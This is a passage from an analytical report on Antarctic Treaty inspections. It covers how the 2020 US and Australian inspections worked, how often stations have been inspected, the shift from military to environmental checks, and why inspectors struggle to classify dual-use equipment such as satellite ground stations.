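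The argument about coverage is strong. If nobody has looked at a station for thirty years, even a few photographs will show whether people are using it and whether it has grown, and they can be compared with what the owner has declared. The benefit to poorer parties is less certain, because a country without an aircraft can't fly an inspection unless it charters a plane or finds a seat on someone else's. Drones may eventually help, but for now satellite images are probably more useful to such a country.

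Press and McGee mention the criticism that Antarctic inspections cannot detect equipment with both civilian and military uses, but say their paper is not intended to debate it. This is a serious omission for aerial inspection, because a photograph can show a satellite dish and perhaps the direction it faces, but not who receives the data. Inspectors on the ground can go inside and ask, though they may still struggle to find out.

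Bulganin's objection that a large territory can hide anything from the air is partly true of Antarctica too. A big military base would be hard to conceal there because everything needed to build and supply it would have to come by ship or plane, but a small store under the snow would be much easier to miss. More flights would therefore be most useful for finding undeclared building work, and much less useful for learning what a state is doing inside a known station.

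## How is an Antarctic inspection carried out?

In February 2020 a team of American officials inspected five sites around Terra Nova Bay, on the Ross Sea coast of Antarctica. The sites were the South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations, a runway that Italy was building, and a protected area. William Muntean, who led the team for the State Department, later described the inspection in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Australian observers had visited two of the stations a month earlier, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020) gives a fuller account of what inspectors do once they arrive.

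### Choosing the sites and the team

Each government chooses which stations to inspect, as there is no set schedule. The previous American inspection in the Ross Sea had been in 2012. Since then, South Korea had opened its Jang Bogo station, Italy had begun its runway, and China had started work on a year-round station at Inexpressible Island.

Some of the American reasons for going had little to do with arms control. McMurdo, the main American base, is about 200 miles away, and when the weather there is bad, a plane from New Zealand may have to turn back. It could potentially land on the Italian runway instead. The Americans also wanted to know how well the three neighbours could cope with an emergency, because McMurdo might have to send help.

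The Americans did not tell New Zealand, which claims this part of the coast, that they were going there. This showed that a territorial claim cannot legally delay an inspection. They also entered the protected area, which showed that environmental protection does not legally bar observers.

In 2017 a contact group, made up of governments that confer between the annual treaty meetings, looked at how inspections work in practice. Its findings are in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017). Germany, Spain and South Africa wanted to circulate a list of stations that nobody had inspected, so that governments could add them to their plans. France replied that the lack of an earlier inspection could not be the only reason to visit a place. Australia preferred to spend limited money on large stations, which can do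 more environmental damage than a small summer hut. The group asked governments to consider how often others had inspected a station, but left them to choose which stations to inspect.

The American team included national security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard, along with experts on science, operations and the environment from two other agencies. Any member could collect information on any subject. Australia sent four people: the head of its Antarctic programme, a lawyer from the foreign ministry, a policy adviser and a field leader.

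Several governments in the contact group described a similar mix as ideal, though Britain did not want to prescribe one. The group's list of useful skills ranges from sewage systems to heritage conservation but omits military expertise, which is a strange gap for an arms control treaty. A team without such expertise could miss something that the Coast Guard officers might have recognised.

### Naming the observers but not the destinations

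In December 2019 the United States told the other parties its inspectors' names and agencies, but not where the team would go or what it wanted to find out. Australia named its observers on 20 December through the treaty's secretariat, in line with a decision the parties had made that year.

American environmental law made a few more details of the planned inspection public. Inspectors need a permit to enter a protected area, and the government must publish the application and allow 30 days for comments. The National Science Foundation's *Notice of Permit Applications Received Under the Antarctic Conservation Act of 1978* (2019), published on 27 December, showed that Muntean proposed to lead inspectors into protected areas at some time in 2020.

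However, the application covered seven areas, from King George Island near the Antarctic Peninsula to Adélie Land on the other side of the continent. Muntean mentions an inspection in only one of them, in Terra Nova Bay. Four of the seven were in the Ross Sea region, so a careful reader of the application might have guessed which coast the inspectors would visit, but not which stations or in which week.

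### Checking what the hosts have declared

Before they left, the American inspectors studied what the host countries had published about their stations. One source was the advance declarations that Article VII requires of expeditions, stations and military personnel or equipment.

For many years governments sent these declarations to one another as diplomatic notes. In 2012 they agreed to use the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), an online database that the treaty's secretariat maintains. They also agreed to report some things the treaty does not mention, such as research rockets. In principle, the database lets a country that cannot afford to travel learn what others are doing across the continent.

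CSIS reports that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report on their Antarctic activities in each of the previous ten years. Over the same period, the number of parties submitting information fell by 20 per cent, and the reports usually left out some topics, including ones the treaty requires. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, when it began building on Inexpressible Island, but it then reported on the two most recent seasons.

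Almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment, which is the worst gap for arms control. An observer who finds soldiers at a station will therefore often have no database entry to compare them with. A blank entry is poor evidence of concealment because nearly every party leaves it blank, and a government that complained about one might have to explain its own reporting record.

At their May 2026 meeting, the parties adopted a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use the EIES, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). Governments already have a duty to provide this information, so the resolution seems unlikely to change much by itself.

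### Getting there

Few countries have an icebreaker like the US Coast Guard's Polar Star available for inspections. The American team travelled on it and finished its inspections in five days, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* (2020).

The Australian observers had a much longer journey. On 2 January 2020 an American plane flew them from New Zealand to McMurdo, and another took them on to Terra Nova Bay, where Italy provided beds and helicopters. Their own ski-equipped aircraft then carried them about 2,000 kilometres to Casey, an Australian station, and on to inspect a Chinese camp on the inland ice. Farther west they stayed at Molodezhnaya, the largely disused Russian station that Australia had photographed from the air in 2010. Bad weather kept them there until 3 February and delayed them again on the way back. They left Antarctica on 27 February,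 eight weeks after they arrived, having inspected six stations.

The contact group asked governments what makes inspections difficult, apart from the weather, which it considered too obvious to discuss. France answered that the main expense is getting around Antarctica, which costs far more than a flight, and that a country without its own ships or aircraft may struggle to organise an inspection at all. It added that suitable officials are often too busy to go.

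These answers may understate the problem. Only nine governments and one environmental coalition replied, and all nine governments had taken part in an inspection since 1998. Countries that had never managed to send observers did not describe what had stopped them.

Governments can share the cost by inspecting together. Argentina suggested that one country could provide the transport while another did the research beforehand and wrote the report. But Australia warned that joint inspections are often harder to plan, and Germany thought that more than three countries would be unworkable. Germany also proposed using tourist fees to help pay for inspecting tourist ships and the sites they visit most. The Environmental Protocol also allows the annual meeting to appoint its own observers, but the meeting has never done so.

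### Does a warning spoil the surprise?

The Americans notified the three stations about 36 hours before reaching the first one, Jang Bogo. According to Muntean, short notice is a customary courtesy that inspecting governments extend because hosts have been so receptive, and it reduces disruption and the risk of a transport emergency. American inspectors have tried to be polite from the start. In 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk instructed the first American team to remember that the other countries in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative.

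Inspectors have good practical reasons to warn a station before they arrive. Without a warning, their helicopter might arrive while another aircraft is using the landing area, or when the station's staff are out on the ice. Australia told the contact group that inspectors may need to make contact in advance to travel safely, avoid conflicts with other work and arrange local transport. South Africa was concerned that a team might be unable to announce itself to a station with poor communications, and then find nobody free to answer its questions.

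The United States and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, insisted that governments must still be able to inspect without notice. Their concern is understandable, since 36 hours' notice gives those running a station enough time to move equipment, put away papers or tell staff what not to mention.

The effect of advance warning depends on what the host might be hiding. No station could dismantle a runway or a large radar in a day and a half, and weather may prevent it from flying anything out. Warning therefore makes a military base little harder to find, but it could make a small weapon or a set of records much harder to find.

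A government with serious suspicions could also skip the courtesy of advance notice and arrive unannounced, provided it had its own transport. The Australians could hardly have done this at Molodezhnaya, where they depended on the Russians for food, beds and a lift from the snow runway. Depending on others for transport may do more to prevent surprise inspections than the courtesy of giving notice does. Muntean recommends that American teams travel on transport operated by the United States, which would help keep surprise inspections possible.

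He still describes the 2020 visit as a surprise inspection, despite the 36 hours' notice. In *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, Muntean (2026) uses the same term for the American inspection of January 2026, which he says answered questions about possible threats to national security. A surprise inspection here seems to mean one that the host learns about too late to make large changes, rather than one made without notice.

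### Inside the station

The Australians reached Jang Bogo on the morning of 5 January. The station leader gave them a presentation, then he and his technical staff showed them round the control room, laboratories, living quarters, stores, garages and fuel tanks. In the wastewater treatment building, the staff drew a sample from the final stage to show how clear the water was. The observers also checked what they could see against the measures South Korea had promised in its environmental evaluation for the station.

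The observers inspected the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island that afternoon. It was then a small group of containers with 21 people, who had arrived about five days before. A site that small takes little time to inspect, but Jang Bogo has 16 buildings, too many to search fully in a morning. The observers could look at equipment such as a generator themselves, but they relied on their hosts for much of what they reported, such as who used the laboratories in winter.

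All three stations gave the Americans access to every area when they arrived in February. The Americans found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and concluded that nobody had violated the rule reserving Antarctica for peaceful purposes. They did find military personnel at Jang Bogo and at Mario Zucchelli, the Italian station, but the presence of military personnel is not in itself a violation. Muntean does not mention in his CSIS article whether South Korea and Italy had declared them.

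The Australian report states that Jang Bogo used no military personnel to support its activities. Both accounts could be correct, because the soldiers may have arrived after the Australians left, or the station may not have counted them as support staff. Either way, the finding depended on when the inspectors came and how they worded their question.

The right of full access is of limited use when nobody is there to unlock the buildings. Germany told Australia beforehand that its Gondwana station, close to Jang Bogo, would be locked and empty, so the observers walked round the outside and looked through the windows. At Russia's Molodezhnaya station, they could enter every area they asked to see, but some buildings were locked and others were too dangerous because of decay or pools of meltwater. Nothing suggests that Germany or Russia had anything to hide, but a locked building on a disused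 site would be a convenient place to store something.

Safety rules could cause a similar problem at a working station. Britain told the contact group that inspectors should follow their host's rules unless the rules restricted where they could go.

Language is another difficulty, because an inspector who can't read storeroom labels or follow a conversation between technicians will miss things a fluent speaker would notice. The Australians and Russians at Molodezhnaya communicated through translation software. France and the United States thought at least one inspector should speak the language of the station's staff, and South Africa suggested taking a translator.

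### Using the checklist

Observers can use checklists that the parties have agreed on. *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* reproduces the 1995 versions, which the parties replaced in 2010. The checklist for stations covers the number and purpose of any firearms, the storage of explosives, and military support and equipment. It also includes many questions about fuel, waste and wildlife. According to the checklist for ships, observers need the captain's consent to inspect a vessel that is not loading or unloading, or one that does not fly the flag of a treaty party.

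The parties made the checklists voluntary and said that observers should not use them as questionnaires. They also asked that each report distinguish what the observers saw from what they took from documents. This is sensible because a host's documents can be wrong, and an inspection that merely copies them adds little.

Some hosts fill in the inspection checklist before the inspectors arrive. Belarus gave Australian inspectors a completed one at its Mount Vechernyaya station, and Argentina and France told the contact group that they prepare them for their own stations. Argentina argued that this reduces paperwork during the visit and gives inspectors more time to look around. Norway was wary of filling in too much beforehand because it thought the most interesting information is what inspectors find on the spot. Both points are reasonable, but Norway's seems more important for arms control,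 because a government would not declare a hidden weapon on the checklist.

### The report and the reply

Under Article 14 of the Environmental Protocol, the inspecting government sends its report to the host, which can comment. The report and any comments then go to all the parties and their environmental committee, the next annual meeting considers them, and they become public. Australia followed these steps for its 2020 inspections, which it carried out under both the Antarctic Treaty and the Protocol. South Korea sent small corrections, which Australia accepted, and China, Germany and Russia sent no comments.

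The United States published its report too, as it usually has. It planned to present the findings at the May 2020 meeting in Helsinki, but that meeting was cancelled because of the pandemic, and the parties next met in Paris in 2021.

Outsiders can read the reports but can't attend the negotiations, and for a long time they also had to wait for the minutes. In 2026 the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out in less than a month, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. This may be a record, according to Walters (2026) in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*.

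### Who has to act on the findings?

Nobody has to follow an inspector's recommendations. Argentina told the contact group that a recommendation is only the opinion of the government that made it, and Spain and the United States agreed that it is not binding. The United States added that station operators have limited resources and may disagree with the inspectors.

Hosts sometimes act on inspection reports. In 2020 US inspectors strongly encouraged China to submit the final environmental evaluation for its new station. Australian inspectors had also found that the evaluation was missing. China submitted it in October 2021. The Environmental Protocol already required the evaluation, so China might have finished it anyway, but the two public reports probably added pressure.

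Molodezhnaya is a less encouraging case. After flying over it in 2010, Australia reported environmental problems there to the other parties. Ten years later, its observers found that the problems had continued, with decaying buildings, waste spread by wind and water, and a ruptured fuel tank with oily sludge in the bottom. The seven Russians working at the station had to clear up a site with around 60 buildings as part of their job. The inspectors thought they were skilled but that the task needed far more people and money. An inspection can describe such a problem accurately, but it does not fund the cleanup.

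Most members of the contact group wanted a way to check what happened after an inspection. France and Britain suggested inviting the host to report back after two or three years. Norway wanted to treat treaty breaches differently from recommendations, and thought a formal review could be useful for breaches. A host can reasonably disagree with a recommendation about fuel hoses, but if observers found a weapons test, the other parties would need to know whether it had stopped.

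## How often have Antarctic inspections happened?

By early 2024 the Antarctic Treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections since the treaty came into force in 1961, according to CSIS. *The utility of inspections*, a University of Canterbury paper by Harding, Strachan and Innes, had already put the number at 386 in 2016. The secretariat counts each trip by one team as one inspection, however many places the team visits. The Canterbury figure appears to count every station, ship, refuge or protected area inspected on each trip.

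The difference is large because some rounds cover many sites. In February 2005, observers from Britain, Australia and Peru travelled on a Royal Navy icebreaker and inspected 27 sites in one round: 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*.

The Argentine diplomat Conde Garrido (2023) gives a third total in *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas*. He found 335 station inspections in the 60 rounds, using the secretariat's database. His total covers more years than the Canterbury one but is lower because he left out ships, refuges, historic sites and protected areas.

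Sources also differ on the American total. CSIS counts 17 U.S. rounds up to 2020, but HSToday called that year's round the fifteenth, and Muntean calls the one in January 2026 the sixteenth. The lower numbers follow the U.S. government's own count. The State Department numbered its 2006 round the twelfth, and the United States carried out two more with Russia in 2012.

Part of the gap probably comes from a joint round that the U.S. State Department did not count. The department's *Antarctica* (2012) describes the January 2012 inspection with Russia as the first joint one by either country, but Conde Garrido lists an American round with Britain and New Zealand in 2005–06. The rest of the gap may come from the period between 2013 and early 2024, for which CSIS counts two American rounds and the department only one.

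The last of the 60 rounds that the secretariat lists was in February 2020. Lin (2024), in *Cross inspection of Casey and Dumont d'Urville research stations*, reports that Australia inspected two stations and a supply ship on the French part of the coast in December 2023, and that France inspected Australia's Casey station the same summer. These and the American round of January 2026 bring the total to at least 63 by December 2026.

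Antarctic inspections have probably happened 64 times. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* describes an inspection programme that included McMurdo, China's Zhongshan and Russia's Progress. This programme matches none of the rounds the Australian Antarctic Division lists between 2010 and 2023.

### The first visits and the pace since

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. An American team followed in 1964 and visited several countries' stations, including two Soviet ones and Argentina's Decepción and Esperanza. American planners did not want surprise visits to disrupt the harmony the treaty was supposed to preserve, so Rusk told the team to keep the inspection friendly.

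New Zealand, an American ally, carried out the first inspections, visiting two American stations before American observers entered a Soviet one. This order probably gave the Soviet Union less reason to take the American visit as an accusation. The United States and its allies also published what they found. According to CSIS, they hoped to show the Soviet Union that inspection need not be hostile, and so make later arms control agreements easier.

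Few governments followed their example at first. Australia, which also began in 1963, made only one inspection in the treaty's first 20 years. The figures from CSIS and Conde Garrido, with the later rounds added, give this picture:

| Period | Rounds | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1984 | 13 (8 of them American) | 0.6 |
| 1985–2000 | 21 | 1.3 |
| 2001–February 2020 | 26 | 1.4 |
| March 2020–December 2026 | at least 3, probably 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

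The pace of inspections more than doubled in the mid-1980s and then held steady for 35 years. Since the pandemic it has fallen to roughly the level of the early Cold War decades. COVID-19 explains why the decline began, since it cut off access to Antarctica for many national programmes, but not why so few governments have resumed inspections. Argentina and Chile had carried out joint inspections in three of the four summers up to 2018–19. The Chilean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Plan Estratégico Antártico 2026-2030* (2025) lists the lack of any inspections of foreign bases since 2019 among the things Chile needs to improve.

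The number of countries taking part in inspections was growing until the pandemic. CSIS counts 12 inspecting countries in the treaty's first three decades and 22 in the next three. Joint rounds account for some of this growth. The first took place in 1988–89. By 2000 only five of 34 rounds had been joint, but 11 of the next 26 were.

### Who inspects, and where

The United States, Britain and Australia have carried out most inspections of Antarctic stations. Conde Garrido credits the United States with inspecting 100 stations, Britain 93 and Australia 46, and concludes that the three carried out just over 70 per cent of all station inspections. Their lead is very large, but this percentage is somewhat too high because he seems to credit each partner in a joint round with every station the team visited. The stations on the 2005 voyage, for example, would count once for Britain and again for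 Australia.

Britain's rank also depends on whether rounds or sites are counted. It has taken part in only eight rounds, fewer than half the American number, but by CSIS's count it has inspected 138 sites of all kinds, more than any other country. Seven of the eight rounds were joint.

By 2023, six of the 29 Consultative Parties had never carried out an inspection: Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay. Uruguay had come closest by sending an observer with the Argentine and Chilean team in 2018–19.

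Most inspectors go to the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent nearest to South America. Dronning Maud Land, south of Africa, comes second, according to Korea (ROK)'s *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections; patterns, uses and scopes for improvements* (2016). The region is remote but has good air links. The paper argues that ease of access often determines which stations governments inspect, and gives King George Island, off the Peninsula, as the extreme case.

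Territorial claims also influence where countries inspect. Six of Britain's eight rounds stayed within the area it claims, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside theirs. In early 2017 they inspected the British station Rothera, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Argentina and Chile undertake joint inspections* (2017). Because the three countries' claims overlap there, each could see the visit as an inspection of a station in its own territory.

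Under Article IV of the treaty, inspecting a claimed sector cannot strengthen the claim. CSIS suggests that claimants mostly inspect their own sectors because they know them and have ships and aircraft there, and because they want to find out what other countries are doing there. Australia is the main exception, as it has also sent observers to the Ross Sea and the Peninsula.

This habit leaves gaps. Countries that claim the same area all have a motive to inspect the stations there, but no country has the same motive to visit the unclaimed sector. Russia's Russkaya station, on the coast of that sector, opened in 1980, and no inspectors had visited it by 2017.

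### Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union hardly used the right to inspect that it had accepted in 1959. CSIS suggests that its general opposition to inspections outweighed its interest in watching its rivals. This is plausible, because sending inspectors into American stations would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to argue elsewhere that inspection was a cover for spying.

But the Soviets did not abstain completely. Conde Garrido's list of inspections at Argentine stations includes a visit to Marambio in 1988–89 by "Rusia", which at that date must mean the Soviet Union. By then the Soviet government had changed its mind about inspection in general, and in 1987 it had agreed to let American inspectors into missile sites on its own territory.

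Soviet abstention from inspections did not exempt Soviet stations, because the Antarctic Treaty requires a state to admit other states' observers even if it never carries out inspections itself. Bellingshausen, which the Soviets opened on King George Island and Russia still runs, had been inspected 15 times by 2023, more than any other station in Antarctica.

Russia resumed inspections in 2012, while it and the United States were trying to improve relations. From 23 to 28 January, a joint team led by the US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry inspected other countries' stations to check compliance with the military and environmental rules. The two governments held a second joint round that December. The stations they inspected that year included China's Zhongshan and India's Bharati, neither of which had been inspected since at least 1998.

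China has carried out two inspections, in 1990 and 2015, since it became a Consultative Party in 1985. The stations it visited in 1990 included Argentina's Carlini, on King George Island. Other governments had inspected China's Great Wall station, on the same island, 12 times by 2023.

### How long does a station wait?

The 335 station inspections took place over about 57 Antarctic summers, from 1963–64 to 2019–20, an average of 5.9 a year. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, there are 76 stations, 40 of them open all year. At 5.9 inspections a year, observers would take about 13 years to visit each station once.

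The estimate is rough because Antarctica had fewer stations in the 1960s and some inspected stations have since closed. A larger problem is that inspectors do not visit stations in turn. The six stations with the most inspections up to 2023 are Bellingshausen (15), Uruguay's Artigas (12), Great Wall (12), South Korea's King Sejong (12), Poland's Arctowski (11) and Brazil's Comandante Ferraz (10). All six are in the South Shetland Islands, just north of the Peninsula, and they account for 72 of the 335 inspections. On average, each of them has been inspected about once every five years, compared with about once every 15 years for the other 70 stations.

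Even 15 years is much too short for some of them. In 2017 the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting received a list of more than 30 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998, when the Environmental Protocol came into force. Many of these are summer camps, and some are no longer in use. But at least five were year-round stations:

| Station | Operator | Opened | Last inspection before 2017 |
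|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrano II | Argentina | 1955 | 1982 |
| Dumont d'Urville | France | 1956 | 1994 |
| Mirny | Russia | 1956 | 1994 |
| Orcadas | Argentina | 1904 | 1994 |
| Progress | Russia | 1989 | Never |

Australia inspected Dumont d'Urville in December 2023, nearly 29 years after the station's previous inspection. By 2023, Belgrano II, far to the south on the Weddell Sea, had been inspected only once, by American observers more than 40 years earlier.

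Progress is the most surprising case because it is in the Larsemann Hills of East Antarctica, close to Zhongshan and Bharati. The American–Russian team that inspected those two stations in 2012 left out Progress, a Russian station, because the team was inspecting only foreign ones. Joint inspections save money, but the partners may end up skipping each other's stations. American inspectors visited the Russian facilities in the Larsemann Hills in January 2026, this time without Russia as a partner.

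The list also includes Kunlun, a summer station that China opened in 2009 at Dome A, one of the highest and most remote points on the ice sheet. No inspectors had visited it by 2017. The 13-year average is therefore a poor guide to how likely a particular station is to be inspected. China can expect observers every few years at Great Wall but could reasonably expect none at Kunlun.

### Why so few?

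One possible reason is that governments are satisfied with compliance. According to the Argentine Council for International Relations (CARI), no inspection has ever found a violation of the rule that Antarctica be used only for peaceful purposes. The British polar scientist Walton, in *Failing to learn from inspections*, credits the treaty's success in large part to the freedom to inspect, which assures politicians that the continent is used only for peace and science. On this view, governments don't need to inspect often as long as they know they can.

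The American round of inspections in January 2026 fits this explanation, since the United States sent a team when it had specific worries about its security. Satisfaction is a less convincing reason for not inspecting places like Kunlun or Russkaya, because a clean record at the stations inspectors have visited is weak evidence about the ones they haven't.

Cost explains the choice of stations better than fear of giving offence does. Governments have inspected Russia's Bellingshausen station and China's Great Wall station more often than almost any others, and have neglected remote stations belonging to friendly countries, such as Dumont d'Urville. If they mainly feared giving offence, they would presumably have avoided Russian and Chinese stations wherever these were. The Modern War Institute, at the American military academy at West Point, argues that inspection rights are meaningful only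 if a state can reach the stations on its own terms.

The Korean paper adds that the return on this spending may be falling. A round takes at least three people and lasts from a week to a few months, and teams keep going back to the same sites and making similar recommendations. A finance ministry might reasonably question the value of a sixteenth visit to Bellingshausen. Inspectors would probably learn more from a first visit to a remote station, but it would cost much more.

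Cost is only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had ships, aircraft and stations around the continent but hardly inspected anyone. China now has five stations and has not inspected since 2015. Both governments had the means to inspect, so their reasons were more likely political. They may have disliked inspection in general or not wanted to encourage other states to inspect more.

Reluctance to offend is harder to detect, because governments rarely announce that they decided against an inspection for diplomatic reasons. In 1964 this concern affected how the Americans behaved at Soviet stations but did not stop them from going. It may matter more to a small country that depends on a neighbour's runway or icebreaker. Such a country would also find an inspection hard to afford, so it is difficult to separate reluctance to offend from cost.

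## Why did Antarctic inspections turn to the environment, and can they still find military activity?

Governments first sent observers into Antarctic stations to check that nobody was using them for military purposes. By the early 1990s the observers were paying much more attention to environmental matters such as fuel tanks, waste and penguins. They could probably still recognise a military base or a store of artillery shells. They would have more trouble detecting military use of a satellite dish that also serves scientists, the kind of equipment that worries American officials today.

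### From weapons to waste

A note introducing the 1995 checklists in *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* describes unannounced inspection as a means of enforcing demilitarisation. It adds that, since the Environmental Protocol, inspections also serve to protect the Antarctic environment and check that parties comply with the Protocol.

Inspectors had already turned their attention to the environment by then. In January and February 1993 British, Italian and Korean observers inspected 16 stations and three tourist ships around the Antarctic Peninsula, spending four to six hours at each. They were the first team to inspect tourist ships. According to the three countries' *Report of a Joint Inspection under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (1994), they focused on environmental issues, including waste disposal and the protection of plants and animals. Two of the five observers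 were Royal Navy officers and the team travelled on a naval ship, HMS Endurance, so a lack of military knowledge does not explain this focus.

The entry on South Korea's King Sejong station contains only two short statements on military matters: the staff were all civilians with no military support, and the station held no firearms or explosives. The observers wrote far more about fuel. The six diesel tanks had no walls around them to contain a leak, and in November 1991 about 15 tonnes of diesel had escaped from a cracked pipe. The observers also recorded a broken incinerator, permits to kill a fur seal and a few penguins for museum specimens, and some tomato plants. Their conclusions about the station cover science, fire safety, waste and fuel, but do not mention peaceful use.

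At Britain's Faraday station, the team found one rifle, with at most 50 rounds, for putting down injured animals. The station's entry records no military support but later lists HMS Endurance, the ship the inspectors had come on, as helping with resupply. The help was lawful and the discrepancy is harmless, but a team looking mainly for military involvement would probably have explained it.

The 1995 checklist for permanent stations has a similar balance. Its 111 numbered items divide as follows:

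| Subject | Items | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms, explosives and military support | 5 | 4.5 |
| Waste | 15 | 13.5 |
| Fuel | 9 | 8.1 |
| Wildlife, protected areas, hazardous chemicals and environmental impact assessment | 21 | 18.9 |
| Emergency response | 4 | 3.6 |
| Everything else, such as staff, buildings, science and transport | 57 | 51.4 |

The number of items is a crude measure, since an inspector can spend an hour on one and a few seconds on another. The four items on emergencies, for example, contain 14 questions. But the balance between topics matters because, as Press and McGee point out, the voluntary checklists generally frame how inspectors work. The communications section consists only of the words "communication facilities", and one item elsewhere covers major aerials. An inspector who followed the list would record that a dish exists, but no item would prompt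 them to ask who receives the data.

In the contact group that reported to the 2017 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, France said that parts of the 2010 checklist, such as those on telecommunications and medical care, go beyond the Protocol, and gave this as a reason not to treat the list as compulsory. France was right about the Protocol, but an inspector checking for military use under the original treaty would most need to examine telecommunications equipment. France seems to have thought of the list as mainly environmental.

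Five governments in the group also wanted inspectors to look at tourist facilities. Australia was less keen, because it thought inspections were mainly for checking the parties' own activities.

Inspectors never stopped checking for military activity. The U.S. State Department listed promoting peace and security as a purpose of its inspections in 2006, though its report that year also had a section on three tour ships. When it announced the joint inspection with Russia, the U.S. State Department (2012) listed environmental impacts first among the obligations the team would review. CSIS counts two American inspection rounds between 2013 and early 2024. Only one included national security officials, and even that team's report dealt mainly with emergencies rather than weapons.

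### Why the emphasis changed

Antarctic inspections turned to the environment partly because the military checks kept finding nothing. By 1990, nearly 30 years had passed without a reported breach of the rule on peaceful purposes, so a government planning inspections had little reason to expect one.

Meanwhile the environment had become a major subject of dispute. During the 1980s the parties negotiated a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, and environmental groups campaigned against it. In January 1989 an Argentine naval supply ship, the Bahía Paraíso, ran aground near the American Palmer station and leaked fuel. Australia and France turned against the mining convention later that year. In October 1991 the parties instead adopted the Environmental Protocol, which bans mining.

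According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Article 14 of the Protocol provides for inspections to promote environmental protection and ensure compliance with the Protocol, consistent with Article VII of the treaty. Unlike Article VII, it expressly gives observers the right to see records, but only those the Protocol requires. A host must therefore show observers its waste records, but could argue that it need not hand over a log of the satellites its dish has tracked.

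Article 14 strengthened a change that had already begun. The Protocol came into force in January 1998, five years after the British, Italian and Korean inspections. But as the three countries explained, the parties had pledged in 1991 to follow it as far as possible in the meantime, and the 1993 team planned its work with the Protocol in mind.

Environmental checks are also easier for both observers and hosts. An observer can photograph a leaking tank and recommend a wall around it, and the host can agree without admitting to more than carelessness. But an observer who suspects that a radio room is used to gather intelligence has to accuse a government of breaking the treaty, usually with much less evidence. This probably encouraged inspectors to concentrate on fuel and waste.

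The title of *Peace vs. compliance in Antarctica* (Tamm, 2018) contrasts the military and environmental purposes of inspection, which compete for a team's time and places. An engineer who understands sewage, for example, may take the place of someone who understands radio signals. But environmental checks can also help inspectors look for military activity. They give inspectors an ordinary reason to walk through every building, and fuel records may be useful for both purposes. If a station burns far more diesel than its declared work should need, an inspector has a good reason to ask why.

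### Has anyone found a breach?

No inspection is known to have found a breach of Article I, which reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, or of Article V, which bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article V does not ban nuclear power, as CSIS notes, so the small reactor that the US Navy ran at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972 was not a violation. New Zealanders visited the station in 1963, when they carried out the first inspection.

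Nobody has reported a breach of either article, so the parties have never had to decide what to do about one. Hosts have acted on some environmental findings, as China did when it submitted its missing evaluation, but this is weak evidence of how a government would respond to an accusation that its station was a military base.

The clean record also depends on how one reads Article I. It lists military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and inspectors can look for all three. Muntean, writing for CSIS, argues that these are only examples and that the words "peaceful purposes only" rule out other non-peaceful uses. If he is right, a station that collected intelligence for a navy might break the treaty even if it held no weapons. A government that preferred a narrower reading could reply that listening to radio signals is not a military measure. Inspectors cannot settle that disagreement by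 searching stations.

Uniforms do not prove a violation either. The negotiators let soldiers support peaceful work because the armed forces had much of the transport that could reach the continent. Some countries still depend on them. The United States, for example, uses an Air National Guard unit to supply remote polar sites, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*

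The rules allow a mechanic in uniform to repair a snow tractor for scientists, but not to take part in a military exercise.

### Dishes, receivers and telescopes

Dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, is harder for inspectors to judge than a mechanic, because its purpose may depend on its software or on where its data go.

A satellite ground station in Antarctica, for example, may be receiving weather pictures for forecasters or reconnaissance pictures for an army. Many satellites that photograph the Earth pass near both poles on every orbit, so a dish in Antarctica can contact them more often than one near the equator. Inspectors can count and measure the dishes and, unless domes cover them, see where they point. With the right instruments, they could also identify the frequencies the station transmits on during the visit.

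But the tracking schedule is on a computer, and the data may be encrypted. Operators can also postpone sensitive work until the inspectors have gone. To find out who uses the pictures, an inspector would need to trace the data to an office in another country, where the Antarctic Treaty gives no right of access.

Navigation reference stations raise a different problem. Each is a satellite receiver at a precisely surveyed spot. Because its operators know its exact position, they can use the signals it receives to calculate and correct small errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks. The corrections help a fishing boat find its position and may also help guide a missile. An inspector could therefore examine the antenna, the receiver and all of its data and still be unable to classify the station as civilian or military.

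The dispute over reference stations is therefore more about what Article I allows than about hidden facts. It also concerns countries other than China. CSIS recommends that Washington study the Antarctic equipment of the American, Russian, European and Chinese (BeiDou) navigation systems. If supporting a system that armed forces use were a violation, the United States might have to explain its own equipment.

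Telescopes are somewhere in between. The high Antarctic plateau has a long winter night and clear, dry air, which suit both astronomy and satellite tracking. An inspector can see the size of a telescope's mirror and ask whether its mount turns fast enough to follow a satellite. However, software determines where the telescope points, and one that surveys the sky for exploding stars will record passing satellites anyway. An army could later work out the satellites' orbits from the astronomers' images.

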